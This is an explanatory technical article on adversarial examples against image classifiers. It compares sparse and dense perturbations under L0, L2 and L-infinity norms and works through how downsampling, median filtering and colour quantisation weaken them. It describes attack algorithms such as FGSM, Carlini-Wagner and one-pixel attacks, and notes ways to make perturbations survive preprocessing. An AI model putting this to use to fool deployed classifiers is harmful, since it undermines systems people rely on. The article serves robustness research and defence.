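# How sparse and dense adversarial perturbations survive image downsampling and colour quantisation

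## Sparse perturbations, dense perturbations and the two kinds of image resolution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In image classification, the best-studied case, a model labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that a person would describe in the same words. Nobody has a formula for what people see, so researchers use a measurable substitute. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the usual definition: an attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, alters it by no more than a fixed amount, and succeeds if the label changes. A targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label.

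The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. A sparse perturbation changes a small share of the pixels, usually by a lot, while a dense one changes most or all of them by a little. Both can fool the same network. But software often alters the image before it reaches the model, by shrinking it or storing its colours more coarsely. Whether the attack still works after that depends partly on how the perturbation is laid out.

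### Stored images, and why systems shrink them

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number in a greyscale image and three in a colour image, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. The usual format uses 8 bits per number, which allows 2^8 = 256 levels, from 0 (black, or none of that colour) to 255. Dividing by 255 makes calculation easier, because every value then lies between 0 and 1, with a gap of 1/255, or about 0.004, between adjacent levels. All sizes below use this scale. Some published figures use the 0 to 255 scale instead, on which a limit of 16 is equivalent to 0.063 here.

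Most attacks compute with real numbers, which must be rounded to those 256 levels to save the result as an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ignore the levels while searching and round at the end. The rounding slightly weakens the adversarial image, and where that matters they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. So an adversarial example saved in the usual format has already survived one small loss of colour precision.

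Images are resized because many classifiers accept only one input size. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and the MobileNet that Xu and colleagues used takes 224 × 224. Both teams used photographs from ImageNet, a large hand-labelled collection whose images vary in size and must be resized first. A phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide loses nearly all of its pixels when it is resized for such a model.

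Reducing the number of colour levels saves storage and bandwidth, and some defenders do it to limit the changes an attacker can make. Xu and colleagues proposed this defence because people can hardly tell an ordinary colour image from one with only 4 bits per channel. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 1 bit (pure black and white) is enough.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

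Write δᵢ for the change to the i-th value in the image. Three norms, meaning measures of size, dominate the literature:

- L0 is the number of values that differ from the original.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

L0 counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, so a limit of 100 lets 100 pixels go from black to white. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so a limit of 0.03 lets every value in the picture shift by up to that amount. L2 depends on both the number and the size of the changes, and it can stay small when a great many values change slightly. In practice, researchers get sparse perturbations by limiting or minimising L0, and dense ones by limiting or minimising L-infinity or L2. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the two approaches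 as opposites. The usual attack changes all pixels under a limit on overall strength, while the paper's attack limits the number of pixels but not the strength of the changes.

L0 figures from different papers are not always comparable. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed. The older JSMA attack counts each changed colour value separately, so one pixel can add 3 to the total. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, call these conventions pixel sparsity and feature sparsity, and use the first. An "L0 of 300" in a colour image may therefore mean 300 pixels or as few as 100. The two counts are equal for greyscale images, which is one reason to use them for worked examples.

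### How the main attacks choose their changes

The norm an attacker minimises affects how the perturbation is spread across pixels. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of four pixel values, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and changes its label once the sum has dropped by 0.8. To change as few pixels as possible, the attacker darkens the first one by 0.2. To keep the largest change as small as possible, the attacker darkens all four by 0.1. To minimise the L2 norm, the attacker darkens the pixels in proportion to their weights, by about 0.145, 0.073, 0.036 and 0.036. All three perturbations lower the sum by 0.8.

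Close to a given image, neural networks often behave enough like a weighted sum for this to work. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same approximation to explain why faint changes can flip a label. If a model has n weights of average magnitude m, and every input value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the weighted sum shifts by εmn. That shift grows with the number of input values, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels over which these shifts can add up.

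The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to every input value, then moves each value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps, clipping the result after each one so that no value is more than ε from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially BIM from a random starting point. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as flat, moves the image to the nearest point on it by L2 distance, and repeats until the label changes.

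The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack searches for an image that minimises the squared L2 length of the perturbation plus a penalty, which stays positive until the target label has the highest score. A binary search sets the relative weight of the two terms. The L-infinity version penalises only the part of each pixel value's change that exceeds a ceiling. It lowers the ceiling by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it, and stops when it fails to find an adversarial image.

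Sparse attacks must also choose which pixels to change. JSMA, the saliency-map attack that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computes how each pixel affects the score of every label. It then picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target label's score while lowering the others, changes both by a large fixed amount, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change. Each round runs the L2 attack and then freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, until the L2 attack no longer succeeds.

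The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. It keeps 400 candidate changes, each consisting of a position and a colour, and combines them to make new ones, replacing a candidate only when its successor does better. SparseFool, from Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight, and moves to the next only when the first has reached the end of its range. Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as magnitudes multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones. Gradient steps update the magnitudes and a score for each pixel, and the mask keeps only the highest-scoring pixels.

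Each pixel in a sparse perturbation contributes much of the effect, so clipping pixel values can make the attack fail. Modas and colleagues adapted DeepFool to favour sparse changes and tested it on the VGG-16 network. The attack fooled the network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 × 224 image. But some of the new values lay outside the valid range, and clipping them back to black or white cut the success rate to 13%. The same clipping has little effect on L2 and L-infinity attacks, where few values leave the range, and none by much.

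### Effective support: sparse and dense as ends of a scale

L0 treats a change of one level and a change from black to white as equal. A better description of how widely a perturbation is spread is its effective support, which Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) use in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a study of how attacks fare under a cap on single changes. It is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes:

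effective support = (Σ |δᵢ|)² / Σ δᵢ²

If n values all change by the same amount c, the effective support is (nc)² / (nc²) = n. When the changes are unequal, it is smaller than L0 because the smaller changes count for less. It ranges from 1 to the number of values in the image. In the four-pixel toy, the effective support is 1 for the one-pixel change, 4 for the even change, and 64/22 (about 2.9) for the shortest L2 change.

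Suppose one attacker changes 100 pixels of a 224 × 224 greyscale image by 0.9 each, and another changes all 50,176 pixels by 8/255, a common limit for dense attacks. The L2 norms are 0.9 × √100 = 9.0 and (8/255) × √50,176 = 7.03. The third row of the table adds a mixed case, in which 100 pixels change by 0.9 and the remaining pixels change by one level each.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Effective support |
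|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels by 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 9.00 | 0.900 | 100 |
| All pixels by 8/255 | 50,176 | 1,574 | 7.03 | 0.031 | 50,176 |
| 100 pixels by 0.9, the rest by 1/255 | 50,176 | 286 | 9.04 | 0.900 | about 1,003 |

The first two rows have similar L2 norms, so L2 alone would not tell them apart, even though the dense perturbation contains about 17 times as much total change. The mixed case shows what is wrong with L0. By that count it is as dense as a perturbation can be, yet 99% of its squared length sits in 100 pixels. Its effective support of about 1,003, or 2% of the image, is a fairer description. (A change of 0.9 also requires a pixel that starts within 0.1 of black or white. A mid-grey pixel can move by only 0.5.)

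Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, criticise L0 for the same reason and use two graded measures instead. One of them, the Hoyer measure, takes the square root of effective support and rescales it so that a single changed value scores 1 and a perfectly even change scores 0. The three rows of the table score 0.96, 0 and 0.86. For colour images, Shirian and colleagues compute effective support over channel values, so its upper limit for a 224 × 224 image is 150,528. The warning about counting applies here too.

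Measured perturbations are less regular than those in the worked example. Xu and colleagues attacked their MobileNet using 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded all three norms. The Carlini-Wagner rows below come from the runs that targeted the next label in the list.

| Attack | Share of pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 3.009 | 0.008 |
| BIM | 98.4% | 1.406 | 0.004 |
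| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 85.0% | 1.312 | 0.006 |
| DeepFool | 98.4% | 0.726 | 0.027 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 32.3% | 0.666 | 0.019 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.3% | 6.825 | 0.898 |

The L0 attack resembles the 100-pixel example, with 0.3% of the image changed, or about 150 pixels, and a peak change of 0.9. The FGSM images are dense but about four times fainter than the 8/255 example. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, usually classed as dense, left two thirds of the pixels unchanged. Rounding probably explains some of this. An L2 length of 0.666 spread evenly over 150,528 channel values is 0.0017 per value, which is less than half a level and would be rounded to zero. The DeepFool row is harder to reconcile with 256 levels. If 98.4% of the pixels had each moved by at least one level, the L2 length would be at least 0.86, so some of those changes must be too small for an 8-bit file to store.

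How sparse an attack can be also depends on the attacker's goal. Against Inception v3, whose input images have 89,401 pixels, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels to get any wrong label, 410 to get a randomly chosen one, and 5,200 (nearly 6% of the image) to get the label the model ranked least likely.

### Smoothness is a separate property

Shuffling the pixels of a perturbation leaves its norms and effective support unchanged, but can greatly change the result of operations that combine neighbouring pixels. We therefore need a second property, spatial smoothness, which describes whether neighbouring changes resemble each other.

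If all 50,176 pixels in the dense example become lighter by 8/255, the image brightens slightly and evenly. If they instead alternate between 8/255 lighter and 8/255 darker in a chessboard pattern, every number in the table stays the same, but the average change over any 2 × 2 block is zero instead of 8/255. Perturbations from real attacks can fall anywhere between these two cases.

A sparse perturbation can vary in the same way. Its 100 pixels may be scattered across the image or fill one 10 × 10 square. Zhong and Liu classify grouped changes separately, as structured sparse perturbations, and give adversarial stickers on road signs as a physical example.

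Duhme and colleagues measure a perturbation's smoothness by how much it changes when blurred, since a smooth pattern changes little. They generated attacks under norms between L1 and L2, and found the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at exponents of 1.3 to 1.5. Among the attacks they tested, sparser perturbations therefore seem to be less smooth, although the definitions don't require this.

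### Spatial resolution, colour resolution and survival

In everyday speech, "resolution" means spatial resolution, the number of pixels in an image, which downsampling reduces. With a downsampling factor of k, each new pixel replaces a block of k × k old ones, so halving the width and height of a 224 × 224 image (k = 2) leaves 12,544 of its 50,176 pixels. Colour quantisation keeps the pixel count the same but reduces colour resolution, the number of levels each channel can take. A bit depth of b allows 2^b levels, so going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the number of levels from 256 to 16.

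The two kinds of resolution are independent. A 112 × 112 image can have all 256 levels, and a 224 × 224 image can have only 16. Downsampling discards or combines neighbouring pixels, so its effect on a perturbation depends on the position of the changes. Quantisation treats each value separately, so its effect depends on the size of the change and where the original value lay between two of the new levels. The same experiments often include a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This reduces neither the number of pixels nor the number of available levels, so results for it do not automatically apply to downsampling.

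An attack survives such preprocessing if the model still misclassifies the altered image afterwards. The amount of perturbation that remains does not alone determine this. An attack that only just crossed the decision boundary may fail after losing a small part of its perturbation, while one that went well past the boundary may still succeed after losing half. A stricter criterion for a targeted attack is that the model still assigns the attacker's chosen label. Under either criterion, the model must also classify the unaltered image correctly after the same preprocessing, since otherwise the preprocessing alone may have caused the error.

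The survival rate is the share of successful adversarial images that still fool the model after preprocessing. If an attack fools a model on 80 images out of 100, and 60 of those 80 still fool it after downsampling, the survival rate is 75%.

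## Work out what downsampling leaves of a perturbation

Downsampling computes each new pixel from some of the old ones, and methods differ in which old pixels they use and how they weight them. The usual methods are linear, meaning that each new value is a weighted sum of old values. Resizing an altered image therefore gives the resized original plus the resized perturbation, so one can calculate what remains of the perturbation from the perturbation and the weights, without the original image. Rounding the resized original and the resized altered image to 256 levels afterwards can change the difference between them by up to one level per value. Software resizes each colour channel in the same way, so greyscale examples are enough.

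### Which old pixels each method reads

Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each k × k block of the original image and ignores the rest. Different programs may copy different pixels. *Geometric Image Transformations*, a page in the manual of the computer-vision library OpenCV, lists an ordinary version of the method and an "exact" version, which it says matches the Python library Pillow, scikit-image and Matlab.

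Area averaging reads every pixel in the block and gives each a weight of 1/k².

Bilinear resizing finds where each new pixel's centre falls in the old image, then takes a weighted average of the four old pixels around that point, with closer pixels weighted more. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, puts the centre of new pixel i at (i − 0.5)k along each axis, with the old centres at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, .... If k is even, the point is equally far from all four old pixels, so each gets a weight of a quarter. At k = 2 those four pixels are the whole block, so bilinear resizing gives the same result as area averaging. At k = 4 they are only the middle four of the block's sixteen pixels. If k is odd, the point lands on the centre of one old pixel, which gets all the weight, so the method becomes nearest-neighbour sampling.

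Lohn checked this by switching on one pixel at a time in a 100 × 100 image and shrinking it to 5 × 5. Only four original pixels affected the output pixel he was watching, and each contributed a quarter of its intensity. With anti-aliasing on, pixels from a much wider area contributed, but each contributed far less.

Bicubic resizing computes each new pixel from a 4 × 4 window of old pixels, weighted by a curve that dips below zero near the edges. Libraries use slightly different curves, but for even k, one standard version has weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along each axis. Brightening a pixel near the edge of the window can therefore darken the new pixel a little.

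Plain bilinear and bicubic resizing read the same number of old pixels for each new pixel, however much the image shrinks. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that signal-processing textbooks advise against this because a smaller image can't hold fine detail, and detail that isn't smoothed away first reappears as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. The remedy is to widen the filter in proportion to k. The table is based on the filter widths that Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, found in the source code of three libraries. A factor of 18 shrinks a 4,000-pixel phone photograph to roughly the size of a 224-pixel input.

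| Method | Old pixels per new pixel | Share of image read, k = 4 | Share of image read, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 0.3% |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 2 × 2 | 25% | 1.2% |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 4 × 4 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Area averaging | k × k | 100% | 100% |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 2k × 2k | 100% | 100% |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | 4k × 4k | 100% | 100% |

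The word "bilinear" in a description of preprocessing therefore doesn't fully specify the filter. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, Pillow widened its bilinear and bicubic filters, while OpenCV and the machine-learning framework TensorFlow did not. (Lohn attributes Pillow's behaviour to resizing in several steps, but the source code seems to be better evidence.) According to PyTorch's *Resize* page, version 0.17 of its torchvision library has since turned anti-aliasing on by default for bilinear and bicubic resizing of tensors, the arrays on which models compute. The library already anti-aliased images in Pillow's own format. OpenCV still defaults to bilinear, although its documentation recommends area averaging as generally best for the look of shrunken images. Resizing with and without anti-aliasing both remain in use. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison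 of image-loading software, explicitly switches anti-aliasing off in torchvision for some of its runs.

### Area averaging

If a perturbation changes a single pixel by M and leaves its neighbours unaltered, the downsampled pixel changes by M/k², because it is the mean of k² original pixels.

For a dense perturbation in which every pixel changes by ε in one direction or the other, the result depends on the signs within each block:

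- If all the signs agree, the mean is still ε.
- If the signs are random, the changes partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) size of what remains is ε/k.
- If the signs alternate like a chessboard and k is even, the mean is exactly zero. An odd k leaves one unpaired pixel in each block, and so a change of ε/k².

The random case is an average over blocks that keep quite different amounts of the perturbation. At k = 2, a block of four random signs cancels completely with probability 3/8, leaves ε/2 with probability 1/2, and keeps the full ε with probability 1/8.

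Real perturbations fall between these cases. Let ρ be the average correlation between the changes at two different pixels in the same block, so that ρ is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The typical size after averaging is then

ε × √((1 + (k² − 1)ρ) / k²)

In large blocks, even slight agreement between signs leaves a much larger perturbation after downsampling. With ρ = 0.2 and k = 4, its typical size is 0.5ε, twice what random signs would leave.

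You can compute what remains of the perturbation in a particular image without estimating ρ. If you subtract the original from the altered image, keep any negative values, and resize the difference with the same function and settings, the output is the remaining perturbation, apart from rounding.

The next table shows the rules applied to the two examples from the previous section: a sparse change of M = 0.9 and a dense one of ε = 8/255, or 0.031.

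| Perturbation and method | Before | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, area averaging | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.056 |
| Dense, same sign, area averaging | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Dense, random signs, area averaging | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Dense, chessboard, area averaging | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated, nearest-neighbour | 0.900 | 0.900 (1 in 4) or 0 | 0.900 (1 in 16) or 0 |
| Dense, any signs, nearest-neighbour | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

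At k = 4, an isolated change loses 94% of its size but is still nearly twice as large as the dense change at any one pixel. It is smaller than the same-sign dense change from k = 6 upwards. At k = 18, the factor for the phone photograph, the isolated change measures 0.7 of a colour level, compared with 8 levels for the same-sign dense change and about 0.4 for the random-sign one.

Downsampling factors are rarely whole numbers in practice. A 500-pixel photograph shrinks to 224 pixels by a factor of 2.23, so some original pixels overlap two new ones, and each new pixel receives part of the change. In these cases the rules hold approximately.

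### Nearest-neighbour sampling

Nearest-neighbour sampling copies some pixels unchanged and discards the rest. If the attacker doesn't know which pixels the software will copy, a change to a single pixel survives at full strength with probability 1/k², where k is the downsampling factor in each dimension, and otherwise disappears.

Downsampling affects a perturbation of 100 scattered pixels more predictably than a single-pixel one. On average, 25 of the 100 changes survive at k = 2 and about 6 survive at k = 4, usually between four and nine. The chance that none survives at k = 4 is (15/16)^100, or about 0.2%. Chance also determines whether the surviving changes are the ones the attack depended on.

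If a dense perturbation changes every pixel by ε, the sampled pixels are still changed by ε, but the pattern can be different. Averaging would erase a chessboard pattern of +ε and −ε. Sampling with an even k instead picks only pixels with the same sign, so the whole image becomes brighter or darker by ε. This is a simple case of aliasing. Attackers can exploit aliasing by changing only the pixels they expect the software to copy, which is a separate kind of attack with its own checks.

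### Bilinear and bicubic resizing

The table below gives figures for the other methods, calculated in the same way. "Isolated" means the largest change that altering a single pixel by 0.9 can cause in any new pixel, and "random" means the typical remaining size of a dense 8/255 change with random signs. The bicubic rows use the standard curve given above.

| Method | Isolated, k = 2 | Isolated, k = 4 | Random, k = 2 | Random, k = 4 |
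|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | 0.169 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Without anti-aliasing, these sizes are the same at k = 4 as at k = 2, because the weights don't change. However, the software is less likely to read an isolated change at all. Plain bilinear resizing at k = 4 uses only 4 of every 16 original pixels, so the entry of 0.225 applies to a quarter of the possible positions, and a change at any other position is lost.

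Anti-aliased filters overlap, so one old pixel affects several new ones. At k = 2, anti-aliased bilinear resizing has weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 along each axis. An isolated change M then leaves 9M/64 in one new pixel, 3M/64 in each of two others and M/64 in a fourth. The total is M/4, as with area averaging, but the peak is lower.

A same-sign dense change passes through all four methods at full strength, because the weights in each sum to 1. A chessboard pattern vanishes under all four when k is even. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Interface Aliases* that every downscaler with fixed-point integer weights turns some nonzero changes into exactly zero. With the bilinear weights just given, changing four neighbouring pixels in a row by +1, −3, +3 and −1 levels can leave no trace, provided the pattern starts at the edge of a filter window. Anti-aliasing changes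 which perturbations cancel, but doesn't guarantee that every perturbation leaves a trace.

Rounding easily breaks exact cancellation. Cakiroglu and colleagues also computed cancelling patterns with real numbers and rounded them to whole levels. None of the 72 candidates cancelled completely, and about 1% of the output values still differed. An attacker who ignores resizing is unlikely to produce a pattern that cancels exactly, but the more a perturbation alternates from pixel to pixel, the closer it comes to cancelling.

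### Isolated and random-sign changes lose the same share of their L2 norm

The drop from M to M/k² is much larger than the drop from ε to ε/k, but this doesn't show that averaging especially weakens sparse attacks. Both figures describe single pixels, and the perturbations occupy different numbers of them. The L2 norm gives a fairer comparison because it covers the whole image.

Area averaging reduces the L2 norms of the sparse and random-sign dense perturbations by a factor of k², provided each of the 100 isolated changes of 0.9 lies in its own block. Each isolated change shrinks to 0.9/k², so the sparse norm falls from 9.00 to 2.25 at k = 2 and 0.56 at k = 4. The dense change keeps a typical size of ε/k, but on only 1/k² as many pixels, so its norm falls from 7.03 to 1.76 at k = 2 and 0.44 at k = 4.

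Some of that fall comes from the smaller number of pixels rather than from cancellation. At k = 2 the image has a quarter as many pixels, so the norm of a same-sign dense change drops from 7.03 to 3.51 even though the change keeps its full size at every pixel. Down-up resizing removes this effect. If the software enlarges the image again by copying each new pixel k × k times, it multiplies every L2 norm by k. The same-sign change then returns to 7.03, while the isolated and random-sign changes end up at 1/k of their original norms.

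Spatial frequency explains why the two match. Any pattern of pixels is a sum of waves, from slow variations across the whole image to ones that alternate at every pixel. An image with 1/k² as many pixels can hold only 1/k² as many waves, and proper downsampling keeps the slowest. An isolated change contains all the waves in equal strength, as does a random-sign pattern on average, so each keeps 1/k² of its squared length before the reduction in pixel count. Downsampling preserves all of a same-sign change, which consists only of the slowest wave, and removes a chessboard pattern, which consists only of the fastest.

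The match holds for any linear downsampling, not only area averaging. Let w_ij be the weight of old pixel j in new pixel i, and N the number of old pixels. An isolated change M at pixel j starts with a squared length of M² and leaves M² Σᵢ w_ij², which averages (M²/N) Σ w_ij² over all positions, with the last sum running over both i and j. A random-sign change of size ε at every pixel starts with a squared length of Nε² and leaves ε² Σ w_ij² on average. Both keep an average share of (1/N) Σ w_ij², so linear downsampling, with or without anti-aliasing, does not by itself single out sparse changes.

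### What separates the two kinds under linear downsampling

One difference between sparse and dense perturbations is how much the attacker can increase them to compensate for downsampling. An isolated pixel must change by k²M to leave a change of M in the averaged image. For M = 0.9 and k = 2 that is 3.6, on a scale that ends at 1. Sparse attacks tend to be near this limit already because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an attacker who may alter only a few pixels usually gains most by changing each as much as possible. The largest changes in their JSMA images averaged 1.000 on MNIST and about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. Their Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needed only 0.650 on CIFAR-10 when it aimed at the next label in the list. Even a change of 0.650 can increase only about 1.5 times before it reaches 1, and k = 2 requires it to increase 4 times.

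A dense attacker with random signs needs only k times the original change, which is 16/255 at k = 2 or 32/255 at k = 4. Nearly every pixel has room for that within its range, though the larger change may break the limit meant to keep the perturbation faint.

A sparse attacker can instead alter the neighbouring pixels too. Filling the whole k × k block restores the full M but changes k² times as many pixels, which makes the perturbation smoother and less sparse.

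Smoothness is the other difference, and probably the more important one. A dense perturbation can be smooth at any size down to a single colour level, and downsampling removes almost nothing from a smooth one, whereas an isolated change can't be smooth. A dense attack isn't necessarily smooth, though. FGSM takes the sign of each change from the gradient, so its pattern depends on the model. Duhme and colleagues' smoothness measure, in its low-pass filter version (the filter keeps only the slow waves), gives a rough idea of how much of a given perturbation will survive. Attackers can also restrict their search to smooth patterns.

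### Why a median filter behaves differently

Researchers studying preprocessing often test resizing alongside a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a window around it. Where the window extends past the image border, Xu and colleagues mirror the image to fill the gap.

Suppose the nine values in a 3 × 3 window run from 0.40 to 0.48 in steps of 0.01, so that the median is 0.44. If an attacker changes the 0.42 pixel to white (1.0), the mean rises by 0.064, but the median only moves to the next value, 0.45. Whitening a second, third or fourth pixel can't push the median past the largest unaltered value. The attacker must change five of the nine pixels before the output becomes one of the attacker's values. For larger windows, Quiring and colleagues put the share an attacker must change at about half.

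The median filter suits sparse perturbations well because it limits the trace an isolated change can leave. That trace depends on the spread of the surrounding values and stops growing once the altered pixel has passed them, whereas under averaging it grows in proportion to the size of the change, M. Xu and colleagues compare sparse perturbations to salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white dots that median filters are particularly good at removing.

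Adding ε to all nine values raises their median by ε, so a uniform dense shift survives intact. A random-sign change also mostly keeps its size. On a perfectly flat patch, each of the nine values shifts by +ε or −ε, so their median does too. Where neighbouring values differ by much more than ε, the same pixel supplies the median before and after the attack, so the median changes by that pixel's ±ε. But that pixel is often not the one at the centre, so the change ends up in a different place, which can weaken an attack that relied on the exact position of each sign.

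Even the chessboard perturbation, which averaging erases, survives a 3 × 3 median filter on a flat patch, because the centre pixel and its four diagonal neighbours share the same value and make up five of the nine pixels.

Window size also matters. Xu and colleagues also use a 2 × 2 window, which has two middle values, and take the larger. On a flat patch, an attacker therefore needs only two white pixels out of four to control the output, but three black ones. This rule also turns the chessboard into a uniform brightening by ε.

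The median is nonlinear, so the shortcut of resizing the difference image doesn't work here. One has to filter both images and then subtract.

### Two hard cases

The changed pixels in a sparse perturbation can be adjacent. If an attacker changes every pixel in a 4 × 4 block by 0.9 and the software then applies area averaging with k = 4, the result depends on where the block lies relative to the grid.

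| Position of the 16 changed pixels | New pixels affected | Change in each |
|---|---|---|
| Block aligned with the grid | 1 | 0.900 |
| Block one pixel off along one axis | 2 | 0.675 and 0.225 |
| Block two pixels off along both axes | 4 | 0.225 |
| Scattered, one per grid block | 16 | 0.056 |

After downsampling, the changes add up to 0.9 in every row, but the L2 norm ranges from 0.9 for the aligned block to 0.225 for the scattered pixels. Even in the worst position, the block's peak is four times that of the scattered pixels. If the block is placed at random, its peak averages (3/4)² of the original change, or 0.51. Every perturbation has an L0 count of 16 before downsampling, so a sparsity limit alone is a poor guide to how much survives.

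Under nearest-neighbour sampling, the block's alignment makes no difference. The software copies one pixel in every four along each axis, so a 4 × 4 block always contains exactly one copied pixel, and one new pixel gets the full 0.9. With 16 scattered pixels, the average number of survivors is also one, but there is a 36% chance of none. On a flat background, a 3 × 3 median filter removes only the block's four corners, because only four of the nine values in a corner pixel's window are changed, while an edge pixel has six.

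The other hard case is a single changed pixel in images of different sizes. With k = 2, area averaging reduces a change of 0.9 to 0.225 whether the image is 32 × 32 or 224 × 224. But the affected pixel makes up 1/256 of the smaller image after downsampling, and 1/12,544 of the larger one. If both images must end up at the same size, for example 32 × 32, the smaller one needs no downsampling and keeps the full 0.9. The larger one shrinks by a factor of 7, so area averaging leaves a change of 0.018, while under nearest-neighbour sampling the changed pixel has a 1 in 49 chance of surviving.

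If the software first enlarges the 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by copying pixels, the single changed pixel becomes a 7 × 7 block, and averaging with k = 7 on the same grid restores it completely. How much of a change survives depends on its width relative to k. So a result for one-pixel attacks on tiny images doesn't carry over to photographs, even with the same attack, value of M and resizing method.

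### A model's output need not shrink in step with the pixels

These calculations cover only pixels. To extend them to a classifier's decisions, we can use the four-pixel model from the previous section, which has weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and changes its label at a drop of 0.8. We arrange the four pixels in a 2 × 2 square, average them, and copy the mean back to all four positions.

The one-pixel attack darkened the first pixel by 0.2. Averaging turns this into 0.05 everywhere, and the sum drops by 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. The largest change in the image has shrunk to a quarter, but the effect on the model has only halved. The attack that darkened all four pixels by 0.1 is unaffected and still succeeds. The attack with the smallest L2 norm now lowers the sum by 0.58 and fails.

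If the weights are 4, −2, 1 and −1, the even attack must now darken two pixels and brighten the other two, so averaging cancels it and the sum doesn't change. The one-pixel attack still lowers the sum by 0.1, an eighth of its original effect.

Neither is enough to change the label. With the original weights, however, an attacker who had darkened the first pixel by 0.4 instead of 0.2 would still have succeeded, because averaging would have halved the drop from 1.6 to 0.8.

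## Work out what colour quantisation leaves of a perturbation

Reducing an image to b bits per channel replaces every value with the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced levels. Xu and colleagues multiply each value by 2^b − 1, round to a whole number, and divide by 2^b − 1 again:

Q(x) = round((2^b − 1)x) / (2^b − 1)

The distance between adjacent levels is the quantisation step, s = 1/(2^b − 1).

| Bits | Levels | Step | Step in 8-bit levels |
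|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.032 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.143 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 255 |

Some programs set the lowest bits to zero instead. At 4 bits this puts the levels 16 apart rather than 17. It also always rounds down, which darkens the picture by about 7.5 of the original levels on average. The reasoning below still applies, with slightly different numbers.

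### Changes much larger than the step

Rounding moves a value by at most half a step. The software rounds both the original and the altered image, so the difference between them can change by at most one step. At 4 bits, the sparse change of 0.9 used in earlier examples is 13.5 steps, and it becomes either 13 or 14 steps (0.867 or 0.933). At 3 bits it becomes 0.857 or 1. At 1 bit it always becomes 1, because the pixel moves from near one end of the range to near the other.

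Weaker sparse attacks also survive quantisation nearly unchanged. The smallest average peak that Xu and colleagues recorded for a sparse attack, 0.650, equals 9.75 quantisation steps at 4 bits, which rounding changes to 9 or 10 steps.

### Changes smaller than the step

Now take a change δ that is smaller than the step. The quantised value stays the same unless the midpoint between two levels lies between x and x + δ. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere between two midpoints, the probability of that is |δ|/s. When it happens, the quantised value jumps by a whole step, in the direction of δ. The average change is therefore

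(|δ|/s) × s = |δ|

So quantisation preserves the perturbation on average, but makes it noisy, because some pixels change by too much and the others don't change at all.

For a dense change of ε = 8/255, the jump probability is 97% at 5 bits, 47% at 4 bits and 22% at 3 bits. At 4 bits, each level except black and white replaces 17 of the original 256 levels. Brightening by 8 levels pushes the top 8 of those 17 into the next group, which gives the 47%. With ε = 1/255, only one value in 17 jumps, or about 6%.

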